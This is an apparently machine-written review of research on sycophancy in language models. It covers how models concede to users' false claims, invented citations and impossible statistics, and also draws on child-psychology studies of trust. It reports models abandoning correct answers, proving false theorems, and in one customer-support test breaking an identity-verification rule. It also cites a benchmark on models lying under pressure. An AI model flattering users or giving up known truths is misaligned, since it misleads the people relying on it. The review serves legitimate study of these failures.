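If a model's deference to a user is partly legitimate updating on evidence, researchers measuring sycophancy have to decide how much the user's word should count. *Pander Score* (2026) tries to exclude legitimate updating by using claims on which users are unlikely to know anything a model doesn't, and by screening out prompts that introduce new evidence. *BASIL* (2025) instead treats the user's belief as evidence. It measures how far the belief shifts the model's probabilities and, separately, whether the shift moves them closer to what Bayes' rule requires or further from it.

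Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, pressed models in the same way whether the user was right or wrong. They asked each of seven models 1,860 questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, repeating each question four times, and kept those that a model answered the same way every time. A scripted user then argued for a wrong answer if the model's was correct, or for the correct answer if the model's was wrong. The user could simply disagree, claim expertise, keep repeating their answer or cite a textbook.

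To analyse the results, they borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that a model's conviction that the user is right varies from question to question along a bell curve, with a higher average when the user really is right. The model concedes whenever its conviction passes some threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

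d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the model concedes to a user who is right, and F is how often it concedes to one who is wrong. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves. Bias, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means the model concedes readily.

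| | Concedes when user is right (H) | Concedes when user is wrong (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable model | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Stubborn model | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

The two models are equally good at telling right users from wrong ones, but the stubborn model would score five times better on a test that counted only abandoned correct answers. Which model is more useful depends on how often users are right. If users are right in 80% of disagreements, the pliable model ends up with the right answer 82% of the time and the stubborn one 58%. If users are right in only 20%, the stubborn model ends up with the right answer 82% of the time and the pliable one 58%.

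### Few models discriminate well

The table gives results for users who claimed expertise, along with each model's accuracy before any pressure, measured on a sample of 360 questions (358 for DeepSeek and 359 for Ministral 8B).

| Model | Accuracy | Concedes when user is right | Concedes when user is wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 82% | 56% | 5% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 61% | 7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
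| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 92% | 82% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 99% | 97% | not meaningful | not meaningful |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 90% | 75% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 44% | 88% | 66% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 40% | 88% | 62% | 0.84 | −0.72 |

Across all four kinds of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d' of roughly 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, and these rates are too close to 100% to estimate its d'. When asked to double-check its correct answers, Llama gave up only 4% of them, so its concessions didn't just reflect a general tendency to change answers.

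General capability is a poor guide to how well a model can tell when to concede. DeepSeek answered far more questions correctly than Ministral 3B but was no better at this. The Ministral models show no clear trend with size. The smallest had the highest d' when users claimed expertise and the lowest when they simply disagreed, with wide margins of error in both cases. The GPT-6 models were clearly better, but they are also reasoning models, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, so their advantage could come from being able to rework the question.

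### Textbooks that don't exist

Five of the seven models were more willing to concede when users cited a textbook than when they simply disagreed. The citations also lowered d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek gave up 55% of its correct answers when users simply disagreed and 97% when they cited a book, even though Basta and colleagues had invented the books cited in support of wrong answers.

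The books cited for right answers were real, such as *Gray's Anatomy for Students*. This is a flaw in the design, because a model that recognised them could tell who was right without considering the question. The flaw should have made discrimination easier, yet discrimination got worse in four models, which makes the result more convincing. However, recognising real books may have raised the GPT-6 models' scores under citation.

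Basta and colleagues assume that an ideal listener would ignore a citation it can't check. That seems too strict, since people who name a textbook may well be right more often than people who don't. So a model isn't necessarily making a mistake when it concedes more readily to a speaker who cites a source, unless it can no longer tell good corrections from bad ones.

Stronger wording had much less effect. Four people rated how much pressure each statement applied, from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable". Only Ministral 14B reliably conceded more to stronger statements, and the GPT-6 models conceded less. De Marez and colleagues found that a user's stated certainty had large effects, but their scale went down to "very unsure", whereas even the mildest user here told the model to change its answer.

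### A prompt that mostly makes models stubborn

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to recheck an answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, and to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. When users claimed expertise, Llama's concession rate fell from 97% to 11% for wrong users and from 99% to 38% for right users. GPT-6 Luna's fell from 7% to 1% for wrong users and from 61% to 32% for right users. Ministral 3B conceded more often to wrong users. Only Llama's d' improved reliably, and part of that gain came about because Llama had previously conceded almost every time, which made its judgement impossible to measure.

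An explicit rule worked better in a second experiment, where the models acted as customer-support agents. They were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never broke the rule in 960 conversations each, however hard the customer pushed. Ministral 3B broke it in 36% of the retained conversations in which an unverified customer claimed authority. A model that abandons nearly every answer can therefore still refuse a forbidden action, at least when it has been given the deciding evidence and told how to use it.

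### What d' leaves out

The user's words were the same whether the user was right or wrong, apart from the names of the books. A model could therefore tell the two cases apart only from the question itself, either because it worked through the question again or because it was less sure of its first answer.

The right and wrong answers came from different questions, and a model may be less confident in its wrong ones. If so, the same pressure would overturn more of them, and d' would be positive even if the model didn't judge the speaker. Ministral 8B, asked only to double-check, changed 33% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. Keeping only consistent answers reduces this problem but can't remove it, since a model can answer two questions the same way four times each and still be much more confident about one of them. Basta and colleagues therefore describe d' as a measure of performance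 on these questions, not proof that a model recognises a valid correction.

### Knowing who is reliable without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, directly tested how models judge speakers. In their stories, two sources disagree about a fact such as where an object is. One source has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. A model has to identify which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, choose which report to accept. The researchers then swap the two records and change nothing else. The swap effect is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the better source, because its choice changes every time, and zero for a model that ignores the records.

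| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen models with two and four billion parameters did badly even at identifying the better source, though they often failed to give a valid answer. From nine billion to 27 billion parameters, identification became nearly perfect, but the effect on the models' choices stayed close to zero. Similarly, Pasquini's three-year-olds could say which woman had been better at answering but didn't favour her names for new objects.

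Prompting got the larger Qwen models to use knowledge they had otherwise left unused. Restating the relevant facts after the story raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Presenting the same facts as a structured record made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.5-9B's effect stayed below one point throughout. These results tentatively suggest that a model may need a certain level of capability before a prompt can get it to use a source's record, but they come from only three Qwen models.

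### Impossible statistics

The same gap appears when models judge what a source says. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one version, an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. But a sample of 2,400 should give an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, and one as narrow as the analyst's would require a sample of about eight million.

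When a model reviewed this claim on its own, it identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. Other criticisms didn't count, because the models criticised every claim they reviewed, including the valid ones. The models did worse on errors that took more specialist knowledge to spot, and none caught an impossible p-value in a marketing study more than 23% of the time.

In the group chat, the models had to settle on an estimate of their own. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

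(model's estimate − others' average) ÷ (analyst's estimate − others' average)

which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one chat, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the analyst's interval "seems unrealistically precise", then settled on 52% to 55%, an influence of at least 0.82.

Across the models and topics, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. For Claude Opus 4.5, that influence was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Flattery can't explain this, because the user had expressed no preference for the analyst; the models were responding to how careful analysis usually sounds.

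In two open models, probes could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim appeared alone, but were close to chance when it appeared in the chat. This suggests that the models weren't checking the numbers in the chat and then ignoring the result. They may not have checked them at all, although the probes would also have failed if the models had encoded the result in a form the probes couldn't read.

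Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. With the checklist, the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts like this produce blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less generally trusted the valid ones less too. But overall trust and the ability to discriminate are separate quantities here, as c and d' are, and the wider gaps show that discrimination improved even as trust fell. The prompt was unrealistically helpful, though, because it told the models which errors to look for.

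### Asking for the judgement separately

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found the same problem when models act on advice. Six frontier models had to download a game without catching a virus, choose a good deal among online listings, or pick a safe fix for some code. Bad advice from another model lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average rating was −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice.

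So the researchers built a system that asks for the rating separately. One query extracts the advised action, another has the model rate it without the adviser's argument, and a third asks what the model would do without advice. A formula then combines the answers and keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. This recovered 36 points of the success rate under bad advice but lost 17 points under good advice, partly because the models did well enough alone that the formula gave the advice little weight. These figures are rough because there were only 24 tasks in all.

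## Knowing better and giving in

In Robinson and colleagues' study, models followed advice that they rated as bad when asked about it separately. Young children can be equally inconsistent. Some accept an adult's account of an event over what they have just seen, and others repeat a wrong answer because their friends gave it. Psychologists explain such cases in two ways, and both suggest tests for a language model that gives in.

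### A voice and an arrow

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Some children heard the experimenter say it was in the wrong place, and others saw her put an arrow there. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who had seen the arrow quickly learned to look in the other place, but those who had heard the claim went on believing it. This suggests that three-year-olds have a particular trust in what people say, on top of any general trust in people.

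But an arrow can mean more than one thing. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, played a similar game with 25 three- and four-year-olds. A "mean" puppet always put a piece of paper on the empty box. The children chose the marked box 62% of the time in the first two rounds and 16% in the last two. Then a "nice" puppet, which wanted the children to win, took over. If the children had learned to distrust the mean puppet, they should now have chosen the marked box, but they did so only 20% of the time. Another 12 children, who met only the nice puppet, chose the marked box 62.5% of the time. A second experiment with an arrow led to the same conclusion.

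The children had apparently learned that the paper meant "empty", so they may never have distrusted anyone. They can't reinterpret a spoken sentence so easily because they already know what it means. To avoid being misled, they have to understand it and then reject it.

*Epistemology for Beginners* suggests, much as Mascaro and Morin do, that young children can treat an assertion as false but are often too trusting to do so. A model that gives in might likewise have the representation it needs but not use it, or it might lack that representation.

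### Holding back the habit of believing

In *Can't stop believing* (2014), Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues asked why some children are more trusting than others. They tested 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half. Each child watched a simple event with an adult and said what had happened. The adult then contradicted the child, who had to settle the disagreement. Over several rounds, some children kept deferring to the adult while others were more sceptical.

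The children also did a spatial conflict task, which measures inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. In this kind of task, an object's position typically tempts the child to respond on the wrong side. The children who kept deferring had more trouble with it. Jaswal and colleagues argue that believing people becomes a habit because it is usually the right thing to do, and that children who struggle to hold back other habits struggle with this one too.

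The evidence is a correlation, and general maturity or attention could affect both tasks. A child who deferred may also have changed their mind, because adults are usually more reliable than two-year-olds and an adult's word is reasonable evidence even against a recent memory. The experiment shows that these children had seen the truth, but not that they still believed it when they deferred.

### Saying it aloud

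*Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (Haun and Tomasello, 2011) came closer to separating what children believe from what they say. Four children from the same kindergarten sat in booths with picture books. Each page showed a family of cartoon animals, with a large father, a middle-sized mother and a small baby, and the opposite page showed one of them again. The children took turns saying which one it was.

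Three of the books were identical, but on some pages the fourth showed an animal of a different size. The child with the fourth book always answered last, so on those pages they first heard three classmates agree on an answer that didn't match their own book. When these children pointed silently before and after the spoken rounds, they were right 97% of the time. But on the conflicting pages they gave their classmates' answer aloud 37.5% of the time, and 18 of the 24 children did so at least once.

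In a second experiment, with 18 new groups, each booth had a lamp. If the lamp was on, the child answered aloud. If it was off, the child pointed, so only the experimenter knew the answer. The table shows the results for the conflicting pages.

| | Spoke aloud | Pointed silently |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 64.8% | 86.1% |
| Classmates' wrong answer | 31.5% | 9.3% |
| The other wrong answer | 3.7% | 4.6% |
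| Children who conformed at least once | 12 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Children who conformed more often than not | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Careless mistakes should produce the two wrong answers about equally often, so the difference between them gives a rough measure of the classmates' influence. The difference was about 28 percentage points when children spoke and 5 when they pointed. The number of children who conformed at least once fell less sharply, but a single careless mistake could put a child in that group. Haun and Tomasello conclude that the children mostly kept their own judgement and changed what they said in public for social reasons.

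But speaking also differs from pointing in that a child who has just heard "Papa" three times can repeat it, while pointing requires finding the right animal in the picture. Some of the public conformity could therefore be a failure to hold back an easy response, as in Jaswal's explanation. Echoing should be quick, though, and children took longer to speak when their page conflicted with their classmates' answers (1.27 seconds, compared with 0.78).

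### Would privacy or restraint help a model?

If children give in to avoid conflict, they should give in less when nobody can hear them. If they give in because they can't hold back a habit, privacy should make little difference, but anything that strengthens their restraint should make them give in less.

The closest equivalent for models is Shapira and colleagues' experiment with a private grader. Privacy made almost no difference there, so the models didn't behave like the children in Haun and Tomasello's study.

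There is some evidence for restraint. In Pandey's experiment, silencing the attention heads that signal a false statement made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic but barely changed its factual accuracy, as if something had been holding agreement back. In Yang and colleagues' study, reasoning before answering stopped two models from adopting false puzzle answers, but it also let them solve the puzzles, so the improvement may not have come from restraint. "Habit" is only an analogy, because a model has no impulse that it struggles to suppress, and the analogy is useful only if it helps explain why the model gives the user's answer.

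### Watching the user's answer win

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage at which a user's opinion takes effect. They tested seven models of roughly seven billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. When the user endorsed a wrong answer before the question, with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the user's opinion turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

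The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would choose if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores of the four options at each layer:

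score = (option's logit − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

For example, if the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, then B scores 1, D scores 0.5, A scores 0.25 and C scores 0.

In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out. Results for prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The model increasingly favoured the correct answer when the prompt left out the opinion, and the user's answer when the prompt included it. In that case, the user's answer dominated from about layer 19.

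In Wang and colleagues' readings, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, which doesn't fit their description of this as the user's opinion overriding what the model has learned. The lack of a strong lead is further evidence against public conformity, because if a model settled on Canberra and then switched to Sydney to please the user, Canberra should lead in some middle layer before Sydney overtakes it. But the logit lens can only read information that is already in the form of an answer, so the fact could still be present in another form. A probe might find it, though the problems with truth probes described earlier would apply.

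The researchers swapped activations between the two versions of the prompt to test whether the late layers cause the behaviour. Inserting activations from the version without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. The opposite swap raised agreement to 47% on prompts with no opinion.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the swap was at layer 32 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and at layer 27 in Qwen, which has 28. So little computation remains after those layers that the swap nearly amounts to copying over the finished answer. Swapping activations around layers 16 to 19, where the preferences separate, would reveal more about how the opinion comes to influence the answer.

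The models also agreed more often when the user said "I believe" than when the opinion was attributed to "they", by 13.6% on average. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed no model's agreement by more than 4.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the activations for different levels of expertise largely overlapped, and concluded that the models don't encode expertise. But overlapping averages can hide a small but usable difference. Expert endorsements also had larger effects in other studies, so the result may apply only to users who claim expertise themselves.

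### Did the model know the answer?

A user can also slip a false claim into a question without stating it as an opinion, as in "Why did Australia move its capital to Sydney?" Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, included 200 questions with false assumptions in their SYCON Bench test. When a model failed to point out the false assumption, the researchers asked it directly whether the assumption was true or false. Each model then recognised between 51% and 75% of these assumptions as false. The researchers conclude that the models had the knowledge and accepted the assumptions out of sycophancy.

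Guessing would produce 50%, however. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it should score

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

A score of 51% then means that the model could answer 2% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 75% means that it could answer 50%. This correction is rough because models don't guess at random. All the assumptions were false, so a tendency to answer "false" would raise the score without any knowledge. A tendency to accept common misconceptions would lower it, and the formula would then underestimate the model's knowledge. The check shows that ignorance doesn't explain all the failures, but it could explain nearly all of them for the lowest-scoring models.

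In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) used harder questions. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of a false statement, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the altered problems. Of the eleven models they tested, GPT-5 did best, but still offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so the comparisons within each model are more useful than these rates.

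To test whether models sincerely believed the false statements, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove each statement's opposite, which was true. It tried to in 97.7% of cases. They call this clear evidence of sycophancy because the model argued for whichever side it was given. The result shows that the prompt controls what the model tries to prove. But a model that couldn't tell which statement was true would behave the same way, and Qwen3-4B solved only a third of the original problems.

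Another of their comparisons is better evidence of knowledge. For problems that required a full proof, the table shows how often models accepted the false version, depending on whether they had solved the original.

| Model | Solved the original | Didn't solve the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.5% |

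A model that can prove the original theorem has much of the ability needed to see that the altered version is false. The first column therefore comes closer to measuring how often a model gives in despite knowing better, and even GPT-5 gave in about a fifth of the time. Telling DeepSeek to check a statement before proving it lowered its overall rate by 34.4 points.

Models may try to prove false theorems more from a habit of carrying out the task as given than from deference to the user. In a further experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were largely unaffected, but the weaker models tried to prove the theorem more often than when it came from the user, by up to 15.6 points. The user's opinion can't explain that increase. The behavior seems closer to Jaswal's explanation of the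 trusting children than to public conformity.

### Correct answers and lucky concessions

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models the same questions in six languages, then challenged the answers with messages such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." They call changing a right answer true sycophancy and changing a wrong answer uninformed deference.

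On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 64.6% of trials. True sycophancy accounted for 23.4% of all trials, and uninformed deference for 41.2%. Reporting only the total would greatly overstate how much knowledge Llama abandoned.

"Uninformed deference" is a harsh name for some of these changes. When a user correctly says that the model's first answer is wrong, reconsidering is sensible. The category also includes cases where the new answer is correct. Pokharel and Agrawal call it "honest uncertainty" when a model keeps a wrong answer, although some of those models may have been confident.

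Their comparison between languages is more revealing. These are the TruthfulQA results for English and Japanese.

| Model | Correct in English | Correct English answers abandoned | Correct in Japanese | Correct Japanese answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 51.3% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 64.3% | 60% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 25.6% | 76% | 23.0% |

Qwen answered slightly more questions correctly in English than in Japanese, but it abandoned its correct answers six times as often in English. The same model answered the same questions in both languages, so neither its size nor a lack of knowledge can explain the difference. The gap of 54 points is also too large to blame on the sample, even with only 100 questions per language. Qwen may have learned to give in to users mainly from English conversations, or it may just respond less to Japanese challenges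 of any kind. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, but a test that included valid corrections in both languages could help, because a model that responded less to all Japanese challenges would also respond less to valid ones.

### When a second question changes the answer

All these studies infer that a model knows the truth from its correct answer to another question or to an earlier version of the same question. But a model may not have a single belief that both versions reveal. "Is this true or false?" calls for checking a claim, so it may bring up knowledge that the model didn't use to answer "Why did this happen?", which calls for an explanation.

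People show the same inconsistency. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. They aren't deferring to the person who asked. Pradhan and Goley found something similar in models. The models recognised impossible statistics in isolation but relied on them in a group chat, where probes could barely detect the error.

The objection is stronger the more the second question differs from the first. Hong and colleagues replaced an open question with a true-or-false one, and Petrov and colleagues reversed the task. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' two prompts differed only in the sentence giving the user's opinion, so that sentence must have caused the change in the answer. Pokharel and Agrawal's model had answered the same question before being challenged. This is good evidence that the model could produce the right answer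 and then gave it up, but it doesn't show that the model still held the right answer while stating the wrong one.

To test that, researchers could keep the user's claim in the conversation and ask the model for both a reply to the user and an entry for a database of capitals that the user will never see. If the model wrote Sydney in the reply and Canberra in the database, it would be doing what Haun and Tomasello's children did. Shapira and colleagues used a private grader in a setup close to this test and found almost no gap, which suggests that a user's claim usually changes the model's answer regardless of what the answer is for.

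### Rewarding two things separately

If models can produce the truth but don't keep to it, further training might help even if they aren't made larger. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, however, training Llama to resist pressure also made it worse at correcting its mistakes. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to avoid this by rewarding models separately for ignoring pressure and for following evidence.

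The training examples pair each question with two passages that support opposite answers. A supposed authority then backs the same answer in both cases. Suppose one passage reports that a treatment works, the other reports that it doesn't, and a Nobel laureate insists that it works. The model should follow the passage each time. A model that always agrees with the laureate gets the second case wrong, and one that always disagrees gets the first wrong.

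The researchers first recorded how a model answered after each passage without any pressure. They then added the pressure, had the model write four answers to each prompt, and scored them with a second model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Two parts of the score rewarded an answer for not contradicting the one given without pressure and for supporting the same conclusion. The other parts rewarded adopting the opposing passage's position and being factually correct, and penalised vague or automatic agreement. Training then made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely.

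To see whether the parts did different jobs, Mohsin and colleagues removed them one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B's training.

| Training | Drift under pressure (lower is better) | Agreement with evidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.031 | 0.182 |
| Without the reward for resisting pressure | 0.155 | 0.175 |
| Without the reward for following evidence | 0.048 | 0.093 |

Without the first reward, the model drifted five times as far under pressure but followed the evidence almost as well as before. Removing the second reward halved the model's agreement with the evidence and increased its drift much less than removing the first did. Training can therefore change the two tendencies largely independently.

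These measures rely on the same automatic judge as the reward, so a model could improve on them by learning to satisfy that judge. Llama's drift on factual questions was also no lower than before the extra training. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test, whose prompts contained suggested wrong answers in a form that the training hadn't used. The share of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models (from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B), but all five still gave in more than half the time. The models had the same number of parameters as before, so training alone produced the improvement.

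The method also gives an authority's unsupported opinion no weight, since Mohsin and colleagues define a model as free of sycophancy only if such an opinion doesn't change its answer at all. That may be reasonable when a laureate contradicts a clear passage, but it is too strict as a general rule. Basta and colleagues' assumption that a listener should ignore any citation it can't check is also too strict.

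### Training a model to be warm

Training can also unintentionally weaken resistance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took replies from real conversations between people and language models and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

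On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. It reached 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply lost knowledge. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than in the originals, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker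 and less consistent effect, and instructions can't erase facts from a model's parameters.

Factual sycophancy accounts for only about 3.6 of the 11 extra points of error, however, because errors rose by 7.4 points even when the user expressed no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure truth margins, so warmth may have reduced the true answer's lead, made the user's words more persuasive, or both.

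Ibrahim and colleagues expected this effect because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing could learn to associate warm language with agreement. It would then behave like people who conform in public, but without their motive, which might explain why its answers don't change when the user can't see them.

### Missing representation or missing training?

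Hong and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models in a debate. Each model had to defend an assigned position, and the user disagreed without giving a reason. When the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B had defended the position in its first reply, it still defended it after one objection 71% of the time, compared with 15% for the tuned version. At 72 billion parameters, the figures were 89% for the base version and 100% for the tuned one. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which makes them look steadfast, and the test used debating positions rather than facts. But the small tuned model could clearly still represent its position, since it had just argued for it. De Marez and colleagues found a similar reversal with model size on factual questions.

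Successful training doesn't prove that a model already had the necessary representation, because training could have created it. A change in the prompt is better evidence because it doesn't change the parameters. Instructing DeepSeek to check the statement halves how often it offers proofs of false theorems, so the model must already have been able to spot many of the errors.

Training helped much less with those theorems. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples, 90% of which showed how to handle a false statement. Its rate of accepting false theorems fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Without that training, the rate fell to 32.1% when a system made the model repeatedly check its own work and warned it about sycophancy. The model's difficulty was at least partly in finding the error, which limited how much encouraging it to disagree could help.

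When a model reliably gives the right answer on its own, whether it resists a user's false claim therefore seems to depend more on how developers trained it than on whether it represents the fact. If a claim takes work to check, the model also needs enough ability, and enough room to reason, to find the error. None of these training experiments tested whether the models represented what the user believed. A model could learn to repeat "Canberra" under pressure without getting any better at recognising when a user who disagrees is right.

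## Whether resistance appears at a threshold or only seems to

Developers can make a model more or less sycophantic without changing its size, so it is hard to tell how size itself affects sycophancy. Some researchers have found that larger models give in more, others that they give in less, and others no clear relation.

### The first reports

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models repeated users' views more often. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends those results to Google's PaLM models. In the tests, the user reveals a view and then asks a question from a political quiz or from a survey of philosophers or language researchers. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% between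 those with 62 and 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised agreement by 26% in the smallest model.

These questions have no correct answers, so the results concern opinion sycophancy and may also partly measure comprehension. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models could be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. A model that can't work this out will match the user only by chance, which makes it look independent.

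They also tested instruction-tuned PaLM models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum when the user gave no opinion, but models of every size tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with it.

Size did matter when Wei and colleagues trained the models to ignore users' opinions. The larger models learned to reject the false sums almost perfectly, while the 8-billion-parameter model started agreeing with all of them. Each model was trained only on claims it had judged correctly when no opinion was given, but the smallest model may have guessed many of those. If so, a model may need to know which claims are true before this kind of training can work. The experiment included no models between 8 and 62 billion parameters, so it can't show how large a model has to be for the training to work.

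### Studies with a right answer

In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models science questions from an easier and a harder set. When a model's first answer was right, the user argued for a wrong one. The table shows how often seven of the models were right at first and how many of those right answers they gave up.

| Model | Right at first, easier set | Given up | Right at first, harder set | Given up |
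|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0% | 93.2% | 31.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.9% | 67.6% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 51.3% | 34.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 98.3% | 36.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.1% | 14.7% | 38.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 62.1% | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 1.7% | 63.6% | 15.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that size has no clear relation to sycophancy, partly because Qwen's 32B model resisted pressure better than its 72B model. That is a fair summary of all 19 models, but on the easier questions the Gemma models improve steadily with size. On the harder questions, most models without special training in reasoning abandoned nearly all their correct answers, so size had little room to make a difference. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did far better than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Models that were more accurate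 before any pressure also tended to resist more.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found a clearer trend in tests of 14 instruction-tuned models on about 42,600 short factual questions. Larger models gave up correct answers less often. Most of the improvement came between one and ten billion parameters, after which it levelled off. But size is ambiguous for some of these models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token.

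*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more of it tended to know more but be less honest. But MASK pressures models by giving them a reason to lie, for example in a press statement. The researchers deliberately avoided prompts that might change what a model believes, so the benchmark excludes much of what happens when a user confidently makes a false claim.

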